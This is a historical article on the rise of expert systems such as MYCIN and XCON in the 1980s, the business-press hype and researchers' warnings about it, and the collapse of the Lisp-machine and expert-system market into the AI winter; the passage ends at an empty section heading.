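# Magazine hype over expert systems in the mid-1980s and the AI winter that followed

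## Expert systems and the money behind them, to 1983

An expert system is a computer program that applies rules taken from human specialists to one narrow kind of problem, such as diagnosing an infection or checking an order for a computer. University researchers in the United States built the first ones in the 1960s and 1970s, and companies began to sell them in the early 1980s. By the middle of that decade, American business magazines were telling readers that artificial intelligence (AI) had arrived in the form of expert systems. Within a few years the market collapsed, and funding for AI and interest in it dropped sharply. People in the field call such a period an AI winter.

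Expert systems grew out of a shift at Stanford University away from the general problem-solving methods that much early AI research had looked for. In the mid-1960s Joshua Lederberg and the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum started DENDRAL, a program that used a large stock of specialized chemistry to work out the structure of unknown organic compounds from laboratory measurements. MYCIN, which gave advice on bacterial infections and the drugs to treat them, grew out of that work from 1972. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of its builders' 1984 book on the program, says that most of what a physician knows is not mathematical, and that few medical problems have a procedure that is both practical and sure to give the right answer. Physicians work largely from judgment and rules of thumb, so the Stanford team began writing those rules down.

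### How an expert system works

A program like MYCIN has two main parts. The knowledge base contains facts and rules, and most of the rules take the form "if A and B, then C". The inference engine decides which rules apply and draws conclusions from them. Because the two are separate, a specialist can correct a medical rule without anyone changing the inference code.

The engine can run through the rules in either direction. Suppose the knowledge base holds "if A, then B" and "if B, then C". In forward chaining, the engine starts from the data. The user enters A, the first rule yields B, and the second yields C. In backward chaining, the engine starts from the question of whether C is true. It finds the rule that would establish C, which requires B, then the rule that would establish B, which requires A, and prompts the user for A. The logic is the same, but backward chaining suits a consultation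 because the program requests only facts that bear on the question.

MYCIN mostly chained backward. One of its rules was, in outline, that if the infection is bacterial meningitis and the patient has serious burns, then there is evidence that the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* is a cause. The engine starts with the goal of identifying the organism and takes up this rule because its conclusion names one. It then checks the conditions, first using other rules to establish from laboratory findings whether the meningitis is bacterial. No rule can deduce whether the patient has burns, so the program asks the physician. If the answer is no, the engine drops the rule and tries another.

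Few of these conclusions are certain, and MYCIN gave each a certainty factor between −1 and +1. For example, a rule printed in *Details of the Consultation System*, a later chapter of the same book, assigns an organism to the family Enterobacteriaceae with a certainty of 0.8 if the organism is rod-shaped, grows in air and reacts in a particular way to a standard stain. The rule's wording for 0.8 is "strongly suggestive evidence".

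Often two rules support the same conclusion. Say that one does so with a certainty of 0.6 and the other with 0.4. Simple addition would give 1, complete certainty, which neither rule warrants. MYCIN instead let the second rule close four tenths of the gap that the first had left open:

0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.76

The order of the rules doesn't affect the result, and partial evidence can accumulate toward 1 without ever passing it. The specialist only has to supply one number per rule. But the method treats every rule as separate evidence. If two rules rest on the same laboratory finding, the formula counts that finding twice, and the arithmetic doesn't reveal the error.

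The Stanford group removed the medical rules from MYCIN and kept its inference engine, producing EMYCIN, a tool for building new expert systems. Companies later sold similar products as shells, meaning expert systems without a knowledge base. Shells had commercial appeal because the same one could in principle serve a bank, a refinery and a hospital. But the customer had to supply the knowledge, which was the larger part of the work.

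MYCIN's conclusions were as good as those of infectious-disease specialists, but the program was not regularly used in medicine, so it did not show whether an expert system could be worth its cost. A computer manufacturer provided the evidence on that question.

### XCON at Digital Equipment Corporation

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), in Massachusetts, let its customers choose their own components, so most systems it sold were one of a kind. A typical order for a VAX computer involved about 90 parts, counting cabinets and cables. Someone had to check that nothing was missing and work out where everything went. DEC had tried more than once to write a conventional program for the job and failed. In December 1978 John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University took on the problem, which led to a program first called R1 and later XCON.

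McDermott's 1981 account, *The Formative Years*, described the program's growth in unusual detail. XCON used forward chaining. On each cycle, the engine compared all the rules with a description of the partly finished configuration and applied one that matched, preferring the more specific rule when two did. A typical rule was, in effect, to check for panel space if the next part to place was a certain kind of terminal interface and a suitable rack had enough free slots. An order took about a thousand such steps.

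The first version had about 250 rules, took three person-months to write and could handle simple orders. McDermott guessed that it had half the knowledge it needed. Five months later it had 750 rules, and two thirds of its knowledge was for special cases. DEC then tested it on 50 recent orders. Six experts checked the output and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. Ten of these involved a finer level of detail than the company's human configurers bothered with. DEC began using the program regularly in January 1980.

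DEC had expected at least 90 percent of orders to come out right, but between May and December 1980 staff filed problem reports on about 40 percent of them. The reports divided fairly evenly among five causes, including faulty input and confusion by the person reporting. The other three causes were faults in the program's own rules or parts data, which affected roughly a quarter of all orders. The fifty test orders had been only a tiny sample of what customers could ask for. The results improved a great deal with correction. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a short teaching summary, credits the program with 80,000 orders by 1986 and an accuracy of 95 to 98 percent.

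The most widely repeated figure for XCON's savings was $25 million a year. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* printed it later in the decade without explaining how it was calculated. The same article said XCON helped salespeople choose parts, but that was the purpose of XSEL, a companion program that McDermott was still developing in 1981. The figure may well be the right order of magnitude, since DEC kept investing in XCON for years, but it is best treated as a reported claim.

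The savings figures also leave out the cost of keeping the system running. DEC planned a group of 12 people around it for the first year alone. Judith Bachant and McDermott titled their 1984 progress report in *AI Magazine* (Vol. 5, No. 3) "R1 Revisited: Four Years in the Trenches", and later figures show how much work maintenance took. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that the program had grown to 6,200 rules in seven years and that about half of them changed every year, which is about sixty a week. Every new DEC product brought new parts and constraints, and each altered rule had to remain consistent with thousands of others. Wright (1993) considered the effort of keeping the rules current and consistent the most serious drawback of the whole approach. DEC eventually designed a new rule language, RIME, and began rewriting the system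 in it, largely to make the system easier to change.

### Why the success was hard to copy

McDermott's account also explains why a company that admired XCON could not simply order one for itself. Experts could not recite what they knew, but they noticed a missing rule when they saw the program make a mistake, so the rules accumulated slowly, one error at a time. For two parts of the job, the experts swore they had told McDermott everything relevant, and he wrote those parts as ordinary fixed procedures, but the experts had left things out. Rules gathered piecemeal also become tangled. When a Carnegie Mellon team rewrote the program in 1980, it eliminated about 150 of the 750 rules by removing repetition, finding more general rules and simplifying the procedure.

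The second difficulty was that the rules worked only in the situations their authors had imagined. One of the main reasons for building XCON was to add parts that customers had forgotten to order, but in July 1980 a plant manager complained about this. When an order was incomplete, as about a fifth were, the plant assembled what it could and contacted the customer about the rest, so a diagram full of extra parts was no use to it. Early versions also laid out the cabinets in a straight line, as though every computer room were indefinitely long, and so could not determine the length of some cables. DEC's staff could fix each gap once they found it, but until then the program lacked the general knowledge a human configurer would have used, such as the fact that rooms have walls.

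Luck also contributed to XCON's success, as McDermott openly acknowledged. If the parts of a VAX are configured in the right order, no step ever needs undoing, so the program hardly had to search among alternatives. The rules for the VAX were also fairly clear, and in 1979 there were only 420 supported components. DEC had nearly started him on its older PDP-11 line, which had more than ten times as many components and vaguer constraints. If it had, he thought, the company would probably never have adopted the program. He called the VAX task "a perfect size". XCON was therefore an unusually favorable case from which to judge what expert systems could do in general.

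### Lisp machines

XCON was also slow. Its inference engine was written in Lisp, the main language of AI research, and by August 1980 an average order took about 15 minutes of processor time on a VAX. DEC wanted less than two minutes, so it turned to a new version of the engine in BLISS, a more conventional language. McDermott expected the new version to take about a minute and a half.

Most AI researchers did not want to give up Lisp. A programmer could change a Lisp program and run it again at once, without the separate translation step that other languages required. Lisp also makes no distinction between programs and data, so a program could examine and edit its own rules. MYCIN's builders said they cared more about saving days of development than seconds of running time, which is sensible when the rules emerge only through trial and error.

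Lisp programs put a heavy load on the hardware. Lisp does not settle whether an item is a whole number, a fraction or a list until the program runs, so the computer must check before it can do even a simple addition. On ordinary machines, this could make the addition take five times as long. AI programs were also outgrowing the memory that the usual research computers could address.

A Lisp machine was a costly workstation designed to remove these penalties. Richard Greenblatt and Thomas Knight began the first at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1973. Lisp machines stored a small tag with each item to record its type, and the circuits checked the tags while they performed the addition, discarding the answer if the check failed. Each user had a whole machine with a large screen, whereas earlier researchers had shared a central computer. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and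 Stefik, 1986) called the style of work this allowed "exploratory programming", in which the programmer builds the system by experiment. The first model from Symbolics, the leading manufacturer, had sold for $70,000, but by 1986 the paper could describe Lisp machines as low-cost.

Lisp machines appealed to young companies that wanted to draw rules out of an expert and test them the same afternoon. That appeal depended on ordinary computers continuing to run Lisp poorly.

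### Japan, the Pentagon and the first companies

For years, much of the money for American AI had come from DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. Even XCON, which DEC paid for, used a rule language that came out of DARPA-sponsored research. In the late 1970s this support began to decline. In *If It Works, It's Not AI*, a thesis on 1980s AI companies based partly on interviews with participants, Phillips (1999) attributes the decline to a lack of clearly useful military results. DARPA had also moved from backing institutions and individuals to backing specific projects, which made AI harder to fund. Researchers started looking to industry for money.

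Plans to sell Lisp machines split the laboratory at MIT. Russell Noftsker wanted to bring in outside investors, while Greenblatt preferred a company that funded itself. They could not agree and formed rival firms, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. Feigenbaum co-founded two software companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp.

In October 1981 the Japanese government announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers that could converse in ordinary language, understand speech and pictures, learn, and draw inferences. The government would put in about $450 million and expected the participating companies to match or double that. A research institute backed by eight large electronics firms opened in Tokyo in April 1982.

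Feigenbaum visited it that August with the science writer Pamela McCorduck. They found forty researchers sitting at long tables, with a couple of Apple IIs and a few minicomputers in a corner. In their 1983 book, *The Fifth Generation*, they argued that knowledge was about to replace land, labor and capital as the source of national wealth. They wrote that Japan had understood this, while the United States, which had invented the technology, had no plan. They compared AI to the automobile in 1890, when hand-built machines were already running but mass production was still to come.

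Feigenbaum's book argued for public money in a field where he had a commercial interest. An MIT academic who reviewed it for The New York Review of Books noted his two companies and complained of "promotional rhetoric". The reviewer recalled that Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, had written in 1958 that there were already machines that could think, learn and create. The reviewer thought Japan's chances of anything like full success were very dim if words like "judgment" and "understanding" kept their usual meanings. That prediction was right. Phillips reports that the project did not succeed as planned and that fears of Japanese superiority proved unfounded. But Phillips also credits the book with stirring up interest and steering funds into AI research.

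Some of the money came from the military. Feigenbaum and McCorduck had quoted a Pentagon official who was ready to pay for an American Fifth Generation if someone could think of a good defense application. In 1983 DARPA launched its Strategic Computing program, which tied research on machine intelligence to three demonstrations: a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. Britain started its own program, Alvey, the same year.

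The new companies now had a foreign rival to point to, a government customer and one success story, XCON. For several years, according to Time, XCON was the only expert system in commercial use by which companies could judge what the technology was worth.

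## What the magazines said from 1984 to 1986, and who objected

The best-known press coverage from these years is a Business Week cover from the summer of 1984, "Artificial Intelligence: It's Here". In *Thinking About Thinking*, George Johnson (1984), a freelance journalist reporting on AI research, placed it just before the August convention of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in Austin, Texas. He noted that Business Week had already announced "the threshold of a second computer age" in 1982. He quoted only the headline of the 1984 story, which shows how the editors sold the issue but doesn't show which systems and forecasts the reporters relied on or what reservations they had.

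The slogan did not stand out in Austin that summer, where a reporter could have taken a bold statement about AI from the industry or from the researchers' own professional body, AAAI. AAAI was handing out bumper stickers that read "Artificial Intelligence: It's for Real". In the exhibition hall, the brochure for ART, a tool for building expert systems, said AI had "finally come of age". The makers of TIMM, a rival product, claimed to have "built a better brain" and pointed out that expert systems don't get sick, resign or retire early. IBM, Xerox and DEC were more conservative, though Johnson thought their salesmen sounded at times like carnival barkers.

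Businesspeople were now the main audience. About 800 people had attended AAAI's first conference in 1980. More than 3,000 came to Austin, two thirds of them from outside universities, and most of the visitors paid $175 a session for beginners' tutorials. The products on display were based on ideas that were more than ten years old but new to these visitors.

Many of the scientists thought the excitement was premature. John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence" and had just finished a year as AAAI's president, told Johnson that he had never thought the problems were almost solved. He compared AI to genetics, in which about a century passed between Mendel's experiments on plants and the discovery of the structure of DNA. His address to the convention was about common sense, such as knowing that a glass will shatter if it falls, and no expert system had any. MYCIN contained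 no model of the human body, and PROSPECTOR, a program for finding mineral deposits, contained no information about what sedimentation was.

### Boom and doubt in print

Business Week remained enthusiastic. In July 1985, according to Phillips, it published "A High-Tech Market that's Not Feeling the Pinch", about a boom that eager investors had created. In February 1986 it published "The Leading Edge of 'White-Collar Robotics'", about start-ups "rushing to cash in" on software that mimicked human reasoning. Judging by their headlines, both articles treated AI mainly as an investment. Investors were indeed eager, but their eagerness was weak evidence that the products worked.

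*Mind Games*, an attack on the AI business in the radical San Francisco office-work magazine Processed World, quoted Fortune calling AI the "biggest technology craze since genetic engineering". It also reported that Fortune had retreated from some of its earlier claims, apparently in August 1984. PROSPECTOR was most celebrated for discovering a deposit of molybdenum, a metal used in steel, but Fortune now told its readers that people had made the initial discovery and the program had found more ore later. The correction mattered because PROSPECTOR was one of about six systems that promoters always cited as proof that rules could capture human expertise.

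The trade press and market researchers, who wrote for potential buyers of the software, were also divided. In June 1984 Computerworld (1984) reported that a team of executives at Litton Industries, a large military contractor, had judged AI ready for "serious problems". The next year a market-research firm, INPUT (1985), headed part of one report "AI Market Exploding", but included a section on factors that would limit growth. INPUT's *Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems* (1985) included the headings "Don't Underrate Problems" and "Don't Undervalue AI Concepts" in its advice.

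General news outlets differed even more. In *The Wizard Inside The Machine*, a 1984 Time article on the software industry, Taylor described a program that let an executive ask a computer for last week's sales report in plain English. He warned that such software was extremely complex and needed very powerful machines, and that AI software would not be widely available for several years. In a wire story, AP (1986) told newspaper readers nearly the opposite. It reported that "smart" machines had "emerged from the realm of fantasy into the American marketplace", and that experts no longer dismissed intelligent ovens or computers capable of anger and ambition. Marvin Minsky of MIT told the reporter that such things were "just a matter of time".

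The AP story shows how coverage could exaggerate without giving a false figure. It put American sales of "thinking" computers at $250 million a year and defined them as machines that imitate the way the brain reasons. Most of the products being sold were far more modest, but the definition made their sales look like evidence that machines could think. The story also placed Minsky's remark about what might be possible one day beside products that were already on the market.

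The most searching of these articles was Kathy Yakal's *Expert Systems*, published in 1985 in Compute!, a magazine for home-computer owners. Yakal asked researchers whether true expert systems existed at all. Paul Smolensky of the University of California at San Diego knew of only one in actual use, DEC's XCON. He also doubted the method, arguing that experts rely on intuition they cannot observe in themselves, so no amount of questioning will extract it. Smolensky was working on a rival approach based on networks that resemble the brain, and Yakal wrote that programs for finding oil were already in everyday use. Still, his answer suggests that even a specialist could name few working systems. Yakal put XCON's savings at more than $2.5 million a year, about a tenth of the figure Time later printed.

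Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist and longtime critic of AI, objected to the term "expert system." He told Yakal that if it means any program that performs expertly, then huge libraries of ordinary scientific and business software qualify. Onboard computers already handled almost all landings of wide-bodied aircraft, a job that takes a person years to learn, and nobody called them expert systems. If an AI laboratory had done that work, he said, "I don't think we'd ever hear the end of it." Such a loose label made it hard to check any claim, including those in the magazines, that expert systems had arrived.

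Software publishers took advantage of the looseness. The Alicia Patterson Foundation, which paid for Johnson's reporting, published another article that opens with an advertisement from the magazine Popular Computing. The ad offered a $199.95 program that was supposed to contain the financial expertise of the writer Andrew Tobias. Some journalists knew about the problem. Roberts, who wrote *Artificial Intelligence* (1984) for the magazine Online Today, later recalled trying to avoid both breathlessness and academic dullness.

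Press coverage could also shift within months, as Phillips shows for 1985. In January a writer in Financial World warned against repeating the intelligent-machine hype of the 1950s, and in February the San Francisco Chronicle listed AI as out of favor with venture capitalists. Business Week ran its boom story in July, and in August the Chronicle named AI among the areas most likely to grow fast. These reports don't necessarily contradict one another, since investors can tire of a field whose sales are still rising. But a reader who followed the subject all year would have seen plenty of warnings along with the excitement. In March 1986 The Wall Street Journal reported in a single headline that AI stocks were prospering while some analysts advised wariness.

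### Melanie Mitchell's complaint

Popular Computing, which had carried the Tobias advertisement, also printed one of the clearest objections to the coverage. Mitchell (1985), in *AI and the popular press*, wrote that some articles were well done and accurate, but that the popular press mostly indulged in "catchy slogans that will sell magazines". Melanie Mitchell later became a prominent AI researcher and returned to the subject of overconfidence in 2021.

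She thought programs that understand, learn and perhaps even feel were valid goals for AI, but distant ones, and that progress toward them would probably be slow. She worried that if magazines and salespeople announced that these goals had been reached, a real but modest advance would look insignificant by comparison. The backlash she feared could therefore happen even if the research went well.

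Mitchell blamed both the press and the people selling AI. She quoted Weizenbaum's remark that those who made the promises were spending "the only capital science has to offer: its good name". By this reasoning, the promises would damage the reputation of researchers in general, including the many who had promised nothing.

### The "Dark Ages" panel

AI researchers had already argued about this among themselves. The last session of the Austin convention was a panel on whether the field could avoid or survive a dark age, and AI Magazine printed the discussion a year later as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). Drew McDermott of Yale University led the panel, which also included John McDermott, the builder of XCON.

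Drew McDermott began by describing the "deep unease" of researchers who had worked in AI for more than about four years, then sketched a worst case for 1989. The Pentagon's Strategic Computing program would collapse because its self-driving vehicles failed to move, and Japan's Fifth Generation project would go nowhere. Every start-up would fail, and the large companies would lose interest. Nobody would be able to get money for anything connected with AI, so researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. He said some people called this the "AI Winter".

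That is one of the earliest appearances of the term in print, but Drew McDermott did not claim to have invented it. Others were evidently already using it, and Johnson also reported in November 1984 that a growing number of researchers expected an "AI winter". The phrase echoed "nuclear winter", then a recent name for the cold and darkness that might follow a nuclear war. Someone had jokingly asked McDermott whether a nuclear winter was what happened when funding for nuclear weapons was cut off.

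He did not expect his worst case to happen, "nor even a milder version of it". He described it to persuade researchers to discipline themselves and educate the public. He then asked the panel whether expectations were too high, and whether the fault lay with researchers, the public, the press or the funding agencies.

M. Mitchell Waldrop, a reporter for Science, spoke for the press. He agreed that much of the coverage was bad, but said this was because reporters write about what their readers care about, and researchers cared about other things. He didn't blame deadlines or a taste for sensational headlines. He had just come from a seminar on AI that Isaac Asimov ran for people from all walks of life. Most of them saw no difference between AI and computers in general. They were excited about computers in schools but afraid of surveillance, losing their jobs and becoming cogs in a machine.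 Waldrop thought these fears were as strong as the inflated hopes and partly justified. He argued that if researchers had something substantial to say about these fears, reporters would have less need to strain for "gee whiz" stories.

He also asked researchers to decide what a good story about AI would contain before they complained about the bad ones. He said an advance in backward chaining would not interest many readers, and a reporter would be suspicious of a scientist praising an expert system that was about to go on sale. When an audience member said that sensational journalism could feed a cycle of boom and bust, Waldrop replied that the sensationalism would fade once reporters found something else to be excited about. He doubted that it had much effect on serious decision makers.

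Roger Schank of Yale called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant". He said the public had always overestimated computers, so it made no difference what people read in Time and Newsweek. He worried instead about large companies. Xerox, Exxon, Texas Instruments and others had started AI groups, but there were not enough trained people to staff them, and many members had only read a book on the subject. Schank predicted that when the groups produced less than expected, the companies' presidents would complain to senior Defense Department officials. Support for research could then suffer even if the technology was sound and only needed more time.

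Schank gave the example of a real-estate developer who wanted to build an industrial park entirely for expert-system companies and thought an expert system contained everything a person knew. When Schank told him that nobody yet knew how to build such a system, the developer answered that this was what an expert system was.

Schank's separation of business from the press is hard to sustain. He mentioned Time and Newsweek, which had a general readership, but did not discuss business magazines such as Business Week and Fortune, which were written for executives. If corporate disappointment was the danger, it matters where corporations got their expectations, and business magazines were one plausible source. Those expectations may also have come from salespeople, consultants and Schank's fellow researchers, so the objection doesn't show that the magazines did the damage, only that he had no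 grounds for ruling it out.

Schank also complained that researchers were giving up science for product development. He admitted his own part in this, since he had founded companies. When he told a colleague that his new educational software contained no AI, the colleague replied, "Oh, sort of like expert systems, huh?" He also recalled that ten years earlier another researcher, Eugene Charniak, had told him he was promising too much. Schank had answered that he could probably do it all in ten years, but he now said he might not manage it in fifty.

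Ron Ohlander of DARPA was more optimistic, though he expected many projects to fail and a shakeout to hit both the hardware makers and the expert-system companies in the "not too distant future". He pointed out that military computer projects of every kind ran late and over budget, but the government kept buying because there were enough important successes. He thought its spending on AI would probably grow. An audience member reminded him that DARPA had cut back research on speech understanding in the 1970s after a five-year project seemed to have failed. Ohlander said the chances of that happening again were "nil".

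B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University thought there might be an "AI dusk", with the bubble shrinking and becoming less fragile. He thought the main mistake was the technical assumption that if a small system worked, a larger one with perhaps 30,000 rules would solve larger problems. In his view, the hard part was analyzing what an expert knows, and some people did this well while others with the same tools could not. He expected AI to be blamed when those others failed. He also expected useful products to be only about a tenth AI.

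John McDermott challenged the session's assumption that disappointed people withdraw their support. He said buyers might overrate what the programs could do, believe that a one-day course was enough training to build one, expect every project to succeed, or expect a finished system never to err. In each case, he argued, they would simply become better informed, and they would still have some useful software, even if it was less than they had hoped for. The potential customers he met were cautious, and he often proposed a grander role for a system than they did.

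This was a reasonable account of DEC, an informed and patient customer that had kept correcting XCON after a poor start. But John McDermott's experience came from an unusually successful project, and he could learn little from it about a company whose first system never worked. One listener objected that much of the big money was going to companies that trained their staff with a book and a tutorial, and that those companies did have high expectations.

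The session took place within weeks of Business Week's announcement that AI was here. Another member of the audience asked whether the panel could name any expert system put into successful operation in the past five years. The questioner said that R1, the original name for XCON, was "fast becoming ancient history", and could see no others. John McDermott named three, including CATS-1, which diagnosed faults in locomotives, but he had not worked on them and didn't know how much their owners used them or how much they saved. He could speak more confidently about DEC, which had four or five newer systems in more limited use. He said the list would be much longer in a few years.

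A man from one of the country's fifty largest companies then offered some reassurance. He said his AI group had four people, who knew very little about AI and admitted it, and they were choosing small problems where the technology might help. To control expectations, they had begun to say "knowledge systems" instead of "expert systems" and were trying to drop the term "AI". Drew McDermott had opened the session by describing a winter in which everyone renamed their projects, and this company had already started the renaming during the boom.

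### How later accounts changed the panel

Popular histories often present the session as a prophecy. In the usual version, leading researchers who remembered the funding cuts of the 1970s warned business that enthusiasm was out of control. In this version, they also described a chain reaction, like a nuclear winter, in which pessimism among researchers spreads to the press, funding collapses and serious research ends. Some accounts attribute the warning to Schank and Minsky, and others to Schank and John McDermott.

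The discussion that McDermott and colleagues published does not support this. Minsky was not on the panel. He taught a tutorial at the convention, and his name comes up in the discussion only because Waldrop had met him at Asimov's seminar. John McDermott disputed that disappointment would lead to a collapse. Drew McDermott described a collapse but thought it unlikely. A later writer could easily confuse the two McDermotts, but the mistake presents the panel's main skeptic about a winter as someone who predicted one.

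The chain reaction is not in the printed text either, though someone may have described it on another occasion. The closest thing in the discussion is Schank's warning, in which the sequence runs from disappointed corporate AI groups to company presidents and then to the Defense Department. He mentioned the press only to tell researchers not to worry about it.

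## How the market failed after 1986, and what part the press played

The makers of Lisp machines were among the first to fail. Ordinary computers were catching up with their products.

Phillips explains the problem through Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every eighteen months. Suppose a Lisp machine runs a program five times as fast as a general-purpose workstation of the same year. If workstations double in speed every eighteen months, a new workstation will match that Lisp machine in about three and a half years. To keep its lead, the Lisp machine's maker has to improve its designs just as quickly. But Symbolics built only 1,000 to 2,000 of its main model, the 3600, and had to recover its design costs from those few sales, while workstation makers such as Sun Microsystems had far more customers.

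The workstations also needed a good version of Lisp, and Symbolics unintentionally helped provide one. In 1983 it laid off a group of programmers working on Lisp for mainstream computers. They helped found Lucid, which sold Lisp for Sun and Apollo workstations. Gold Hill brought out a version for personal computers (PCs) the next year and had sold more than 6,000 copies by 1986.

Symbolics had to cut its prices. Phillips reports that the price of its machine fell from $140,000 to $40,000 in six years, although Bobrow and colleagues put the first model's price at $70,000. A Symbolics computer and a Sun looked similar on a specification sheet. Tom Knight, who helped design the original Lisp machine and joined Symbolics at the start, told Phillips that the Symbolics was still much more productive in the mid-1980s but cost twice as much.

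Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI) had other troubles. By the end of 1983 it had sold only 23 machines, all handmade. Texas Instruments bought a quarter of the company that year but grew tired of its manufacturing problems, so it licensed the design and started selling its own Lisp machine, the Explorer. Texas Instruments then won an order for 400 machines from MIT, where LMI's technology had originated, at prices LMI couldn't match. LMI had raised $40 million by November 1985, although its sales in 1984 were only $10 million. It filed for bankruptcy on April 1, 1987.

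LMI was losing to other makers of Lisp machines while the market was still large, so cheap workstations were not the main cause of LMI's failure. Phillips cites an estimate of $200 million for the Lisp machine market in 1986, of which Symbolics had 58 percent and LMI 13 percent.

Symbolics lasted longer. According to Phillips, it was becoming clear by 1987 that everyone who wanted a Lisp machine had one. The company had signed ten-year office leases in 1986, expecting growth that never came, and it struggled to find tenants for the space. Its president and its chairman, Russell Noftsker, disagreed about whether to concentrate on current products or new hardware, and both resigned. The company then put its technology on boards for Macintosh and Sun computers and returned to profit for a time, but it filed for bankruptcy in January 1993. By then, Xerox had shut down its Lisp machine spin-off,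 in 1989, and Texas Instruments had dropped the Explorer, in 1991.

Lucid's revenue never exceeded $5 million a year, even though it sold Lisp for the cheaper machines that had won the market. Most of the companies that had turned away from expensive Lisp hardware didn't want Lisp on cheap hardware either.

### The expert-system companies

Four companies, known in the trade as the Gang of Four, led the market for expert system shells. They had raised $72 million between them by 1986. The table draws on Phillips and, for events after 1998, on Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*.

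| Company | Founded | Raised by 1986 | Main products | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 1979 | $15 million | ART | Split in two in 1995; a buyer acquired the part that kept the name in 1999 |
| IntelliCorp | 1980 | $29 million | KEE | Moved away from expert systems after 1989; sold its assets in 2019 |
| Teknowledge | 1981 | $17 million | M.1, S.1 | Merged with a manufacturing-systems firm around the end of 1988; closed between 2007 and 2010 |
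| Carnegie Group | 1983 | $11 million | Knowledge Craft | Sold to the British firm Logica for $35 million in 1998 |

IntelliCorp, Teknowledge, Carnegie Group and Inference had all planned to grow by selling software, which costs almost nothing to copy. But few customers could turn an expert-system shell into a working system without help. At IntelliCorp, the company's engineers built or closely guided most of the successful systems. In the last six months of 1985, Teknowledge made half its sales from services and only a quarter from software. Custom work brought in 90 percent of Carnegie Group's revenue in 1986, and the company had never made a profit by 1989. Consulting kept Inference in business from 1988 to 1990. But a consulting business can grow only by hiring more people, and the venture capitalists who had backed these companies wanted products.

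The shells showed early signs of being hard to use. In Software Memories' *AI memories*, an analyst who helped Teknowledge raise money recalls that the company's standard demonstration was a program of about 40 rules that chose a wine to go with a meal. The analyst suggested something more serious, but Teknowledge said it didn't have the resources. The analyst later regretted not taking this as a stronger warning.

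The products also worked poorly with the computers that customers already owned. An expert system for a bank or an airline needed data from the company's databases, which ran on programs written in other languages. Connecting the two often required Lisp programmers, who were scarce and expensive. Phillips concludes that companies deployed very few of the expert systems built in the 1980s.

Teknowledge recognized the problem early and announced at the end of 1985 that it would abandon Lisp for C, a more common language, but the switch didn't save it. Customers who outgrew M.1, its cheaper shell, had to rewrite their rules for the more powerful S.1, and by 1988 a rival was selling a simple shell for $99. Teknowledge lost $10 million that year on revenue of $14 million.

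Prices for finished applications fell even faster. Palladian, founded to sell expert systems that gave business advice, charged $136,000 for a copy of its manufacturing program in 1987. Later that year it sold the whole product to Carnegie Group for $30,000. By 1990 Carnegie was selling a PC version for $4,000.

Customers who did build a system then had to maintain it. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, a history column in Communications of the ACM, argues that the software market collapsed mainly because most companies couldn't develop the necessary skills. They had bought software to automate expertise and found that they needed new experts to maintain it. DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems in 1989, which few companies could afford. The column compares expert systems with relational databases, which also came out of research laboratories and reached the market through start-ups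 at about the same time. Those start-ups, including Oracle, prospered.

Many early expert systems were short-lived, but Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, found that missed technical or economic targets did not explain this. The most important factors were managerial: users didn't accept the system, its developers left, the company mishandled the move from development to maintenance, or the company's priorities changed. Changed priorities ended IntelliCorp's project with the airline Northwest Orient, a system meant to get the best possible price for each seat. Northwest merged with another airline during development and stopped the work as a distraction.

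### DARPA's retreat

Government money had hidden some of these weaknesses. Chuck Williams, a founder of Inference, told Phillips that DARPA's Strategic Computing program had given aerospace firms $700 million to become expert in AI. According to Phillips, this spending created an artificial market for tools that many AI companies came to depend on. Inference had weaker ties to the leading university laboratories and found DARPA contracts harder to win, so it had to seek private customers, which later helped it survive.

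Several companies were already in trouble in early 1987 as government interest declined. At the end of that year DARPA gave up its main effort to build a self-driving land vehicle, the failure Drew McDermott had listed first in his worst-case scenario. According to Communications of the ACM, Strategic Computing's work on speech recognition had gone well, but other projects had disappointed, and the Reagan administration's budget cuts added to the pressure. DARPA's leaders moved its computing research toward high-speed numerical calculation. On the 1984 panel, Ron Ohlander had ruled out such a retreat.

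Phillips writes that DARPA's research money had made up a large part of the AI market but doesn't say how much of it the agency cut. The cuts can't explain the whole failure, because LMI was bankrupt months before DARPA dropped the vehicle, and the shells would have been difficult to use whoever was paying for them.

### Forecasts and results

In 1986, forecasts for the AI market in 1990 ranged from $2 billion, in Financial World, to $12 billion, from the consulting firm Arthur D. Little. Phillips puts actual revenue at about $400 million on average, a fifth of the lowest forecast and a thirtieth of the highest. Gill similarly reports that a market predicted to be worth $4 billion turned out to be about a tenth of that size.

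The comparison is imprecise, partly because Phillips doesn't say which products each forecast included, and "AI" could cover Lisp machines, shells, consulting, robots and vision systems. Phillips took the $400 million from a Wall Street Journal article of July 1990, so it can't be a final total for that year. The thesis also warns that reputable magazines printed very different figures for the same year, and calls its own yearly estimates only a rough gauge. Still, differences in definition are unlikely to explain the gap between $400 million and $12 billion.

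Forecasts for expert systems alone were also steep. Phillips cites Business Week figures of $74 million in sales for 1985 and a projected $800 million for 1990. Cutter Information Corp.'s trade newsletter *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990) estimates that vendors sold about 4,500 mid-priced tools for PCs and workstations in 1989, compared with its forecast of 7,000. It estimates that they sold about 237 tools for mainframes, the large central computers that big companies relied on, compared with a forecast of 400.

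Sales of both mid-priced and mainframe tools were still higher than in 1988, when vendors had sold about 3,500 and 175 respectively. Revenue from the mainframe tools doubled, from $11 million to $22 million. The newsletter's editors called their method "less than scientific", and they had reason to be hopeful because they were writing for people who built expert systems. But if their figures were even roughly right, part of the software market was growing in the middle of the AI winter, led by companies such as Aion, whose tools ran on the mainframes customers already had.

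### What stayed in use

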